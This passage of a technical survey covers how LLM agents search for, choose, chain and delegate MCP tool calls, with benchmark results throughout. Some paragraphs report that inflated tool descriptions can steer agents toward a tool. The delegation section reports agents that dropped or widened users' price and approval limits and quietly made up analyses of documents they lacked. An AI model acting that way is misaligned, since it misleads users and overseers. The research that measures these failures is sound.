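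On ToolRet, Arcade's system put every needed tool in the top ten for 45.2 percent of requests, against 28.8 percent for BM25. It did much better when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used it on 30 office workflows involving Gmail, Salesforce and similar applications. Codex's first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions, or 93 percent. However, Codex was searching only 100 tools, because Partee and colleagues wanted to compare the system with a fixed list of the same 100.

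The first searches missed 24 required calls, and Partee and colleagues attribute only one of these misses to the ranking. The agent found ten of the tools later, when it searched for a part of the task it had left out at first. No search returned the other 13. Partee and colleagues conclude that most misses came from how the agent split the task. The ten tools found later support this well, but the 13 are harder to judge from the counts alone, since a search can fail because of a poor request or a poor ranking. If the conclusion is right, a better search engine would help less than an agent that lists everything it needs before it starts.

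The table shows how costs changed when the agent searched instead of receiving all 100 definitions.

| Agent | Input tokens | Total bill | Tasks completed, search / fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | −17.2% | −5.5% | 276 / 273 of 327 |
| Claude Code | −39.6% | −21.8% | 74 / 76 of 81 |

The bill fell by less than the token count because providers charge only about a tenth of the normal price for text they have recently processed. A fixed list of definitions is mostly such text, so removing it saves relatively little. For Codex, the 95 percent interval for the bill ran from a 12.0 percent saving to a 1.3 percent increase. The larger saving for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cannot be attributed entirely to removing the list, because in those runs Arcade's gateway also kept large tool results out of the conversation, which could have been done with a fixed list too.

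Each search adds a turn in which the client sends the conversation again. Codex workflows with one search used 28 percent less input than with the fixed list, and those with three used 32 percent more. On short look-ups with 8 to 37 tools available, searching raised input by 22 percent. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools, or when an agent searches more than 0.63 times per tool call, five times the rate they observed. Arcade's customers start with a median of 30 tools, so many of them are close to the point where searching stops saving money.

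### Choosing among similar tools

Once the short list is in the context window, the model has to choose among tools, and often several could do the job. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) examined the listings of 367,174 MCP tools. Among the tools for sending email, 169 records had the name `send_email`, and these used 78 different sets of parameters. The most common set, with fields for the recipient, subject, body, CC and BCC, accounted for only 14.8 percent of the 169 records. A model choosing between two such tools sees nearly the same name and description but quite different schemas.

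To find out which differences affect the choice, the researchers offered five models two, three or five tools that could all carry out a request. The tools differed in a single field, and the researchers rotated their order. They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard way of analysing choices among options:

Pr(Y = i) = exp(β·x_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(β·x_j + γ_j)

Y is the position of the chosen tool. x_i is 1 if the tool in position i has the version of the field under test and 0 if it has the alternative. β measures how strongly the model prefers that version, and γ_i measures the advantage of being in position i.

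If one of three tools has the favoured version and position is ignored, its chance of selection is e^β / (e^β + 2), which is one third when β is 0. Li, Qiao and Gao found a median effect size of 1.48 for server names, which would give the tool 69 percent of the calls, and 3.82 for parameter schemas, which would give it 96 percent. These medians cover only the effects that clearly differed from zero, so they overstate what an average edit would do.

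The table gives the results with three tools. The examples come from the email task.

| Field | Versions compared | Clear effects |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | `email-server` or `message-server` | 19 of 29 |
| Tool name | `send_email` or `send_gmail` | 6 of 29 |
| Description | With or without an explanation of the parameters | 21 of 30 |
| Parameter schema | `to` and `body`, or `recipient_id` and `message` | 23 of 28 |

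Schemas had the largest and most consistent effects. In tasks where one tool had separate fields and the other packed the same fields into one object, most models preferred the separate fields. Where descriptions had a clear effect, models preferred the fuller one. In the email task, however, the effect depended on how many tools had a full description. Gemini strongly preferred the tool with a full description when only one of the three had it, but slightly preferred the tool without it when two did.

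The details of the schema effect suggest that the models were partly judging what each tool did, so the effect may not be simply a fault in choosing between equivalent tools. When the recipient field in one of two email tools was named `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose that tool only 1 to 10 percent of the time. They chose it 35 to 51 percent of the time when the field was named `receiver`. A reader could reasonably take `recipient_id` for an account number, which the request didn't supply. When both tools had the same written explanation of the field, the preference largely disappeared. MCP tools often lack good field descriptions, and adding them would therefore prevent some of these odd choices.

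The strongest evidence that models choose tools by function comes from a test with two email tools that were identical except that one had an optional field for copying in another person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models mostly chose whichever tool came first. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose the tool that could send one and filled in the field correctly in every valid trial, even if that tool came second. But if that tool also used the name `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53 to 67 percent of trials.

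A schema can also affect how well an agent uses a tool after choosing it. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote tool schemas in up to 32 ways without changing what the agent could do, for example by merging or splitting tools. Across eleven models, success ranged from complete failure to 97 percent depending on the schema alone. Perhaps models tend not to choose tools whose schemas they would fill in badly, which would be a sensible preference. Li, Qiao and Gao never ran the tools, so their results can't show whether this is so.

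### Position and boasts

When tools don't differ in any important way, models tend to choose the first one listed. In the order-placing task, when two tools differed only in the name of the tool or its server, all five models chose the first in 92 to 100 percent of trials. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, where GPT-4.1 correctly used the first of two identical tools in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent. This is harmless if the tools are identical, but if two hotel search tools have nearly identical listings and different prices, the Lisbon agent may pay more because the client happened to load the more expensive one first.

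Faghih and colleagues also edited descriptions while leaving the tools unchanged, and tested each edited tool alongside the original in both orders. When they added that a tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and should be called whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used it about seven times as often as the original. A combination of edits, including a claim that OpenAI trusted the tool, raised this to twelve times. Adding only that the tool was actively maintained led GPT-4.1 to choose it about four times as often. Both providers and attackers can easily add such claims.

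These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones seem to resist some bad choices better. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted six types of faulty or unsuitable tools among the real ones. For instance, some returned stale data, and others required a password the agent didn't have. The average share of tool calls that went to planted tools ranged from 1.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

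Inflated claims were the most effective trap for the stronger models. Across six commercial models, they worked in 21.6 percent of the tasks where they appeared, compared with 9.4 percent for the next most effective type. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units`, a tool advertised as having research-grade accuracy, instead of `convert_units`. More modest wording reduced GPT-4.1's error rate on this type of trap only from 57.9 to 49.2 percent.

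Some agents noticed their mistake and switched to a proper tool. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 9 of the 11 tasks where it fell for a trap, and Llama did so in 18 percent of a much larger number of such tasks. Agents completed 52 percent of the tasks in which they recovered and 16 percent of those in which they didn't. Checking the result after each call may therefore help more than further improving how agents choose tools, at least when the result shows that the tool was a bad one.

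More reasoning before choosing a tool would not necessarily reduce these effects. Li, Qiao and Gao turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, which may have exaggerated the effect of position. But in Faghih and colleagues' tests of ten models, o4-mini, which OpenAI built for reasoning, was the most sensitive to assertive wording.

### Selection by measured quality

Zeng and colleagues' solver would have ignored all these sentences and compared figures such as price and past reliability. MCP definitions have no standard fields for such figures, so a model choosing the best hotel search has only the provider's description to use. The assumption that clients choose components for their function still holds fairly well, particularly when the request rules out the alternatives, but the assumption that they also choose for quality doesn't, because the agent lacks the information.

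Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured how far choices depart from an even split among tools that do the same job. They gave seven models groups of five such tools and computed

δ = ½ · Σ_i |P_i − 1/5|,

where P_i is the share of calls that went to tool i. The measure is 0 if a model uses all five equally and 0.8 if it always uses the same one. The models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37, and several favoured the same tools. How closely a description matched the request was the best predictor, but the features that the researchers tested explained less than 40 percent of the variation.

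Familiarity from training may also partly explain which tools an agent chooses. When the researchers trained a small model further on text full of references to one language-detection service, the service's share of calls rose from 0.6 to 12.8 percent. A provider could therefore gain customers by having more text about it on the internet, whatever the quality of its service.

Their remedy is to have a small model remove the tools that can't do the job and then pick one of the rest at random. The filter almost never let through an unsuitable tool, but it also removed about 11 percent of the suitable ones. Choosing at random is fair to providers and stops an agent from calling the same slow service every time. It only partly helps the employee going to Lisbon, because a random choice is sensible only if the remaining tools are equally good.

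Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording won't solve the problem, because nothing ensures that a tool's description matches what it does. They want agents to have records of each tool's past behaviour, pooled from many users by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. The two proposals could be combined, with a language model identifying which tools can do the job and a solver like Zeng and colleagues' choosing among them using measured prices, delays and failures. Gateways such as Alibaba Cloud's and Arcade's are well placed to collect those figures, since every call passes through them, but both rank tools mainly by how well their text matches the request.

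## How an agent plans and chains calls

Once an agent has a short list of tools, it has to decide which one to call first, what arguments to send and what to do with the result. The third of the eight assumptions is that someone can check the order of these calls before execution. Most of the older methods had a complete sequence before they bought anything. Most LLM agents choose one call at a time, so at the start there may be no sequence to check.

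### The agent loop

Let g be the user's request together with the tool definitions, a_t the agent's action at step t, and o_t the observation that comes back, such as a result or an error message. Before step t, the history is

h_t = (g, a_1, o_1, ..., a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}).

The history determines the next action, the environment returns an observation, and both join the history:

a_t ~ π(· | h_t)
(s_{t+1}, o_t) = Step(s_t, a_t)
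h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)

Here π is the language model, which gives each possible action a probability, and s_t is the state of the world outside the agent, such as the number of seats left on a flight. The agent never sees this state directly. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of making a call.

For the Lisbon trip, with its limit of $1,500, the first four steps might be these:

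| Step | Call | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for direct flights | $1,180 | $320 left |
| 2 | `find_hotel` for two nights | Room near the venue, 240 | Affordable if 240 covers both nights |
| 3 | Look up the hotel's terms | $240 is the price per night | Total of $1,660, which is too much |
| 4 | Search for flights with one stop | $940 | Total of $1,420, with $80 left for local transport |

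The fourth call depends entirely on the result of the third, and nobody had to write a branch for it. But the loop doesn't separate look-ups from purchases, so the agent could have paid for the direct flight after step 1, before it found the cheaper one.

Long loops are also expensive, because the client sends the whole history to the model at every step. If the request and definitions take D tokens, and each call with its result adds c tokens, then n steps require

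n·D + c·n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. With D = 5,000 and c = 1,000, ten steps take 95,000 tokens and forty steps take 980,000.

### Four ways to chain calls

The example above follows the most common method, ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"). The model writes its reasoning before each call, and the reasoning, the call and the result all enter the context window. A client can check only the next call before it runs, by comparing its arguments with the input schema or asking the user to approve it. ReAct agents typically fail by losing track of the task, because they have no list of what remains to be done. They may repeat a call, forget the budget halfway through a long history, or stop before filing the expense claim.

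Other agents plan first. The model reads the request and the tool definitions and writes out all the steps: search for flights, search for a hotel, add up the prices, pay for both, file the claim. A second model or an ordinary program then carries them out, and it can give each step only the earlier results that step needs. A person can read the plan before anything happens. But the model writes the plan without having seen any results. This plan works only if the flight and hotel fit the budget, and when they total $1,660, the next step no longer makes sense. Most such systems then let the model write a new plan, which the user may not have approved.

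A dependency graph adds to the plan a record of which steps need the results of which others. A program can then run every step whose inputs are ready, and the total time is that of the longest path through the graph:

T = max over paths P of Σ_{i∈P} d_i,

where d_i is the duration of step i. Suppose a flight search takes six seconds, a hotel search four, a look-up of airport transfers two, and adding up the prices one. In sequence they take 13 seconds, and with the three searches in parallel they take seven. The results of the parallel calls can also enter the context window together, which saves several rounds with the model. Before execution, a program can check that no step waits for itself and that every input has a source. The typical fault is a missing dependency. If the model treats the two searches as independent, the hotel search may use a check-in date that doesn't fit the flight,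 and neither call will return an error.

The model can also write code that calls the tools as functions, which the client runs in an isolated environment. The code can compare 20 flights with 30 hotels, and only what it prints enters the context window. Standard programming tools can check the code's syntax and list the tools it calls. However, since output schemas are optional in MCP, the model may have to guess a result's field names. A wrong name usually causes a visible crash, but misunderstanding what a field means is worse. If the code wrongly treats 240 as the price of the whole stay, it will repeat the mistake in all 600 comparisons, and no model will read the intermediate values.

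Agents often combine these methods. A coding agent, for example, may work step by step but run a short program at each step.

### Comparison with workflows and classical planners

In a BPEL process, every branch exists before the process starts, so a checker like Cheng and colleagues' can follow the paths. But the process has no branch for an event nobody foresaw, so when one occurs, it stops or passes the case to a person.

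Classical planning lets a program find the sequence, but every action must declare its preconditions and effects. If a state s is a set of facts, then action a is possible when pre(a) ⊆ s, and it produces the state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) and add(a) are the facts that the action makes false and true. Booking a room might require the facts "dates fixed" and "card valid", and add the fact "room reserved". A program can check any sequence by applying this rule to each action in turn and testing whether the final state contains the goal.

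Pesl (2025) writes in *Adopting Large Language Models to Automated System Integration* that these classical methods always produce correct results, but that errors in the formal modelling make the solutions brittle. "Correct" here must mean correct according to the model. If the description of a hotel omits its deposit, a valid plan can still fail at check-in.

| Method | Who sets the order, and when | What a program can check first | After an unexpected result |
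|---|---|---|---|
| BPEL | Developer, before the process runs | Every path | Follows an existing branch or stops |
| Classical planning | Planner, before execution | Preconditions, effects and goal | Plans again from the new state |
| ReAct | Model, one call at a time | Arguments of the next call | Chooses another call |
| Plan first | Model, before execution | Whether the named tools exist | Writes a new plan |
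| Dependency graph | Model, before execution | Missing inputs and circular dependencies | Writes a new graph |
| Code | Model, before each program runs | Syntax and the tools called | Follows the code's error handling or writes new code |

A program can easily check the form of an LLM agent's plan, but it cannot check whether the steps make sense together without declared preconditions and effects, which MCP definitions lack. A person or another model can judge this, but neither gives the guarantee that Cheng and colleagues wanted.

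The third assumption, in the form most of the older methods used, therefore fails for ReAct agents and holds only in part for the others. Designers can still satisfy the weaker version, that someone can inspect the next series of calls before it has consequences. They can let the agent search step by step and then require it to submit a complete list of purchases for approval, much as McIlraith and Son did. Someone must first sort the tools into look-ups and purchases, because a client can't rely on an unknown server's annotations to do so.

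### Language models in service composition

Researchers in service composition have mostly used language models to write compositions in advance. Pesl and colleagues built Compositio Prompto, which prompts a language model with a task in ordinary language, the documentation of the available services, and schemas for the composition's input and output. The model returns a Python program that calls the services, which the developer can read, test and reuse. Pesl considers this the main difference from an LLM agent, which calls tools while it works out its answer and leaves no reusable program.

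In a case study from the car industry, only models with more than 70 billion parameters solved any of the tasks perfectly, but even the much smaller Llama 3 8B came close to the researchers' own solution. Pesl concludes that such programs are useful recommendations that an engineer can finish with little work. The study didn't measure how much time this saves, and its models are now old. The design is less dated because it keeps a step where someone can check the order of calls.

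Georgievski and Aiello (2025), in *Initial Steps in Integrating Large Reasoning and Action Models for Service Composition*, also from Stuttgart, rate automation on a scale borrowed from self-driving cars. At Level 0, people do everything by hand. At Level 5, a system handles the whole process alone, from interpreting the request and finding services to composing, executing, monitoring and adapting the result. They place most established methods, including classical planners, at around Level 2, and list four challenges on the way to Level 5:

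- understanding requirements that the user leaves implicit;
- integrating services with different interfaces, data models and patterns of behaviour;
- executing a composition and adapting it when conditions change;
- reasoning about compatibility and substitution among very many services.

A review of nine earlier projects that used language models found that nearly all dealt with finding services, but only one covered monitoring and adaptation. More than half relied on the user to supply technical material, such as the formal documentation of each service, which undermines the purpose of letting users make requests in plain language.

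The proposal combines two types of model. A large reasoning model would interpret the request and plan, and a large action model, trained to operate software, would make the calls and recover from errors. This division already looks dated, since leading models now do both. The agent in the Lisbon example handles the whole process in a single loop, where it monitors progress through each observation and can adapt with each new action. That resembles Level 5, but the scale describes how much a system does without help, not how often it succeeds.

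### Bridging mismatched interfaces

Agents handle integration, the second of the four challenges, better than the older systems. Suppose the flight tool returns an arrival time of "00:40, 15 MAR 2027", and `find_hotel` needs a check-in date written as yyyy-mm-dd. A BPEL developer would write a converter that returns 2027-03-15, but a traveller who lands at 00:40 needs the room from the night before, so the right date is 2027-03-14. The developer could add a rule for late arrivals once someone noticed the error. A language model can often work out the right date from the context, even though neither provider designed its tool to work with the other's.

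The best evidence that this works widely comes from *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks on real MCP servers. In 98.6 percent of the tasks, the agent has to combine tools from at least two servers, and in most of them it has to use the results of earlier calls as arguments for later ones. The best of the 20 models in the paper passed 82.2 percent of the tasks without hand-written converters. Malformed arguments were the main cause of 6.9 percent of all failures, and misread results were the main cause of another 7.6 percent. Together, these failures make up about 5 percent of all attempts.

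However, a BPEL converter is code that someone can test once and then trust. An agent redoes the conversion on every run, perhaps differently, and usually leaves no separate record of the rule it used. Agents that chain calls by writing code avoid part of this problem, because anyone can read the conversion in the program.

### Results on real servers

Experts wrote the tasks in MCP-Atlas as ordinary requests that name no server or tool. The reference solutions average 9.8 calls. For each task, the agent receives 6 to 37 tools, including the 2 to 8 it needs. This largely removes the problem of missing tools, so the results mainly reflect how well agents choose and chain calls.

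In one task, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, and the start date and location of the company's own most engaging campaign. The correct answer consists of five claims, including that three campaigns tie for first place. A language model judge scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0, and the agent passes if the average is at least 0.75. GLM 4.5 found the paper but searched for the campaigns in a database about construction companies, reported that there was no such information, and scored 0.4. GPT-5 found the campaigns in a Notion database and scored 1.

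Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, publishes newer scores. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the leaderboard with 88.1 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2 and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8. The margins of error are about two points, so the order of these three is uncertain. The older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69.8 percent under the same rules.

These figures somewhat overstate how much work gets finished. An answer passes with three of four claims right, but a trip with a flight, a hotel and local transport is unfinished if no expense claim has been filed. Half of the tasks are public, and all but one of the 20 models in the paper did better on that half, by up to 9.6 percentage points. Bandi and colleagues don't take this as proof that the models had seen the tasks in training. The score also ignores the order of calls, and an agent that took a harmful step before giving the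 right answer would still pass.

The failures are more informative about planning. Bandi and colleagues used an automated system to assign one main cause to each of about 6,900 failures. Faulty tool use, such as calling the wrong tool or none at all, accounted for 36.7 percent. The rest came from errors such as misunderstanding the task, combining results wrongly and stopping too soon, which was the most common single cause at 18.7 percent.

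Early stopping had largely disappeared in newer models, but their failure rates fell by much less. The table shows each cause of failure as a share of all tasks.

| Model | All failures | Stopped too soon | Combined results wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.4% | 12.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.7% | 0.9% | 4.9% |

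GPT-5.5 almost never stopped too soon, which cut failures of that kind by 11 points, but the total failure rate fell by less than five points. Probably many of the tasks that GPT-5.4 abandoned were hard, and GPT-5.5 kept working on them but went wrong later.

A BPEL process can't stop too soon in this way, because it runs until it reaches its last step or a fault. A written plan might give an agent similar protection, but MCP-Atlas can't show whether it does, because it doesn't compare methods of chaining. It recommends that agents check, before stopping, which parts of the request they have covered, and that they check the final answer against the results they collected.

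### Tools without meaningful names

An agent that calls `find_hotel` at the right moment may be reasoning about what the tool does or only recognising a familiar name. To separate the two, *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave 28 system-administration tools random names such as `fn_efc8` and disguised their parameters and result fields, so an agent had to try a tool to find out what it did. Each model attempted 20 episodes of five consecutive tasks, with up to 100 actions per task.

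Toh and colleagues then added three difficulties, first separately and then together. Under drift, seven of the 28 names changed places between tasks. Under random failure, 15 percent of valid calls timed out. In the third condition, agents had to finish some tasks within ten actions of a trigger. The table shows how often agents completed all five tasks.

| Condition | Average of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
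|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal names | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random names | 32% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random names and drift | 23% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Random names and timeouts | 26% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Random names and ten-action limit | 19% | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| Everything together | 3% | 0% | 20% | 25% |

Two thirds of the fall from 93 to 3 percent comes from the random names alone, which the three strongest models handled perfectly. Weaker models often failed to detect that a tool had changed. For example, Qwen 3.6 27B had used `fn_fc40` to search for files. After that name moved to another tool, the model kept calling `fn_fc40` with different search patterns and attributed the empty results to a wrong file name.

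The strong models coped with drift, but inefficiently. The seven names changed places in a cycle, so an agent with good notes could trace where a tool had gone. In a cycle of three, for example, the tool at A moves to B, the tool at B to C, and the tool at C to A. An agent that needs the file reader calls its old name, A, and gets a response from the network test, which its notes list under C. It calls C and gets the directory listing, which used to be at B. It then calls B and finds the file reader. At each step the agent only has to call the old name of whichever tool just responded, so it doesn't need to know that the names form a cycle or how long it is.

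With seven names in the cycle, this method takes at most six extra calls. Each task needs four tools, so the expected cost per task is

(1 − C(21,4) / C(28,4)) · 6 ≈ 4.25 extra calls,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the bracket is the probability that at least one of the four tools has moved. After the first task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 23.7 actions more than the five a task required, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 31.9. Toh and colleagues compare these figures with 4.25 and get ratios of 5.6 and 7.5. That somewhat overstates the cost of drift, because the agents also explored unnecessarily when no names moved. Subtracting their actions in that condition leaves about 19 for Gemini and 21 for Claude, which is still more than four times the expected cost.

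The agents rarely followed the chain of names after meeting a moved tool. Gemini called the next name in the chain within three actions 11.0 percent of the time, compared with 10.8 percent for a random choice among the names it already knew. Claude did so 14.1 percent of the time, compared with 10.6 percent for a random choice. A stored table of names and functions raised Gemini's rate only to 12.8 percent, although the table often contained the information it needed.

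With more reasoning, Claude completed all 20 episodes under drift, up from 60 percent, and repeated fewer searches. Its method changed little, though, and it followed the trail no more often. Real updates rarely exchange tool names in a cycle, and Toh and colleagues describe the hidden names as a worst case. Still, a classical planner with the same notes and a rule for how names move would have found the shortest route, while these agents mostly tried one tool after another until something worked.

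## Delegating work to other agents

An agent's plan can include calls to other agents as well as to tools. A worker agent runs its own loop, but to the orchestrator its result looks much like that of any other call. The fourth assumption is that a client can use a component without knowing its inner workings. This holds easily for a hotel search, but less easily for a worker that interprets its instructions and makes its own plan.

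### What passes between an orchestrator and a worker

A worker usually starts with a nearly empty context window. The orchestrator writes it a message describing the subtask, and the program that runs the agents adds a role description and a set of tools. Sometimes the two agents share a folder of files. The worker doesn't see the orchestrator's reasoning, earlier calls or conversation with the user. It may take dozens of steps, but it returns only a short report, which usually leaves out the searches that failed and the options it rejected.

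Both messages compress a long history into a short text. Let h be the orchestrator's history and m = C(h) the message it writes. The worker's actions depend only on m and on what the worker observes for itself. If two histories h and h′ produce the same message but require different actions, no worker, however capable, can act correctly in both cases unless it finds the missing fact elsewhere.

Suppose the Lisbon agent has bought a flight that lands at 00:40 on 15 March. It tells a worker to book two nights near the conference centre from 15 March for under $500. Those instructions would suit a flight that landed at noon, but this traveller needs a room from the night of 14 March. A worker that follows them will leave the traveller without a bed on the first night, and its report of a room for $480 will look like a success. The worker could ask when the flight lands, but the message gives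 it no reason to.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call this loss a coordination tax. In return, each agent has less to read. In the earlier example of a long loop, one agent needed 980,000 input tokens for 40 steps. At the same rates, five agents (an orchestrator and four workers) taking ten steps each need 5 × 95,000 = 475,000 in total. The saving shrinks or disappears if the workers repeat each other's searches or need long exchanges to agree.

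*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what gets lost in delegation. It covers more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private files and tools and acted for a different person or organisation. When agents delegated work, they frequently dropped, narrowed or widened their users' limits, such as price ceilings and approval requirements. Some asked another agent to analyse a document that only the requesting agent had. A few recipients pointed this out, while others produced an analysis from assumptions without mentioning that the document was missing. Lead agents also routinely submitted their final work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

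Smaller tasks show similar problems. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) examined failed attempts by agents to solve puzzles together. The most common errors included moving without confirming the layout of a cube (109 cases) and giving a partner incomplete information (78 cases). These labels are somewhat uncertain, because four expert annotators agreed only moderately on whether the agents had established the shared facts (a kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

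### Five architectures

Kim and colleagues compared five ways of arranging agents. In the first, a single agent does everything in one loop. In the second, independent workers attempt the task in parallel, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them. In the third, a central orchestrator assigns work to its workers, reads their reports and may assign them more work. In the fourth, agents with no leader debate as peers until they reach a consensus. The fifth is a hybrid, with an orchestrator and workers who can also exchange some messages directly.

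| Architecture | Turns per task | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peer-to-peer | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Central orchestrator | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 5.1 |

A turn is one round of reasoning and response by any agent. Trace-level error amplification estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the recorded runs.

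In Anthropic's research system, which the company described in 2025, a lead agent serves as the central orchestrator. It divides a question among workers, which search in parallel, and then combines what they find. The agent teams that Claude Code offered in 2026 are closer to the hybrid design. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes the agents in these teams as sharing a task list and messaging one another. A large number of agents working together also produced OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

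Teams of agents are expensive to run. Anthropic reported that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The increase over a single agent is smaller, because a single agent also uses several times as many tokens as a chat.

### When a team does better than one agent

Kim and colleagues gave every architecture the same tools, task prompts and average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, to separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of using more tokens. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks in all five architectures, for a total of 180 configurations. They ran eight of the models on two more benchmarks, adding 80 configurations, because Anthropic had withdrawn the ninth.

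The table shows the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change with a team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | A weaker team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Central, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Peer-to-peer, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Peer-to-peer, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
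| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Central, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The recorded runs suggest why the results differ so much. In Finance-Agent, one worker could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed operations, all without waiting for each other, and the orchestrator combined the findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centrally coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

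The fixed token budget in this study made this worse, because coordination left teams fewer tokens for reasoning. A single agent had about 670 tokens for each of its 7.2 turns, whereas a hybrid team had about 110 for each of its 44.3. A company that gives its team a larger budget may get better results, but at a higher cost.

A team's results also depended on how good one agent already was. Kim and colleagues found that additional agents brought little or no gain once a single agent succeeded on about 45 percent of tasks. They derived this ceiling from a regression of success on 19 predictors. Two terms contain the number of agents n, apart from a small one for repeated work:

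0.040 · log(1 + n) − 0.236 · P · log(1 + n)

Here P is the single agent's success rate, and both P and the logarithm are on standardised scales. The two terms cancel when P = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 percent. Above that rate, the model predicts that more agents reduce performance.

The exact figure deserves little weight. The 95 percent interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data would fit quite different ceilings. The −0.236 is significant in the ordinary analysis (p = 0.004), but not after allowing for the similarity of results within a benchmark (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call the ceiling their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passes the test they cite is the one for P itself, which shows only that teams also do better on tasks that single agents find easy. It is still plausible that gains generally get smaller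 as single agents do better, since a single agent that already succeeds leaves less to improve.

The full model explains a modest part of the variation, with a cross-validated R² of 0.373. A much simpler version that uses only model capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add almost nothing. But the full model correctly predicted the best architecture for 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 54 percent for a model based on capability alone. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and predicting success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark proved much harder.

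The amplification figures are also easy to misread. A value of 17.2 doesn't mean that independent workers get 17 times as many tasks wrong. They succeeded on 37.0 percent of tasks, against 46.6 percent for a single agent, so the ratio of their failure rates is

(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) ≈ 1.18.

In the regression, amplification had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.658), but its interaction with the single-agent success rate was significant. Kim and colleagues used one amplification value per architecture for all six benchmarks, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the architectures.

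The types of error are better evidence for a central orchestrator. Agents under an orchestrator failed to use a fact established earlier in 8.3 percent of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for the baseline. Apparently, an orchestrator that reads all the reports can restore some of the context lost in delegation. Hybrid teams, which have extra communication channels, had the most coordination failures, 12.4 percent compared with 1.8 percent for central teams.

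Kim and colleagues also ran three later models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 rose only from 45 percent alone to 48 percent with its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36 to 50 and Gemini 3 Flash from 34 to 48. This fits the idea that weaker single agents gain more. The regression wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, when it was best for none. The test covered a single benchmark and models from 2025. Leading models now pass more than 85 percent of MCP-Atlas tasks alone, and if a similar ceiling holds there, a team would add little.

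### Failures within a team

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the failure taxonomy that most later work uses. Six annotators studied runs of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 failure modes, which fall into three groups. Agreement between annotators was high, with a kappa of 0.88.

| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
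|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking | 23.5% | Stopping too soon; checking partly or not at all; approving a wrong result |

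Less than 1 percent of the failures came from an agent withholding information, while 6.8 percent came from an agent not asking for clarification. An orchestrator would therefore do well to ask workers what they left out. These shares describe frameworks and models from 2024 and 2025, so they are a baseline and may not match current systems.

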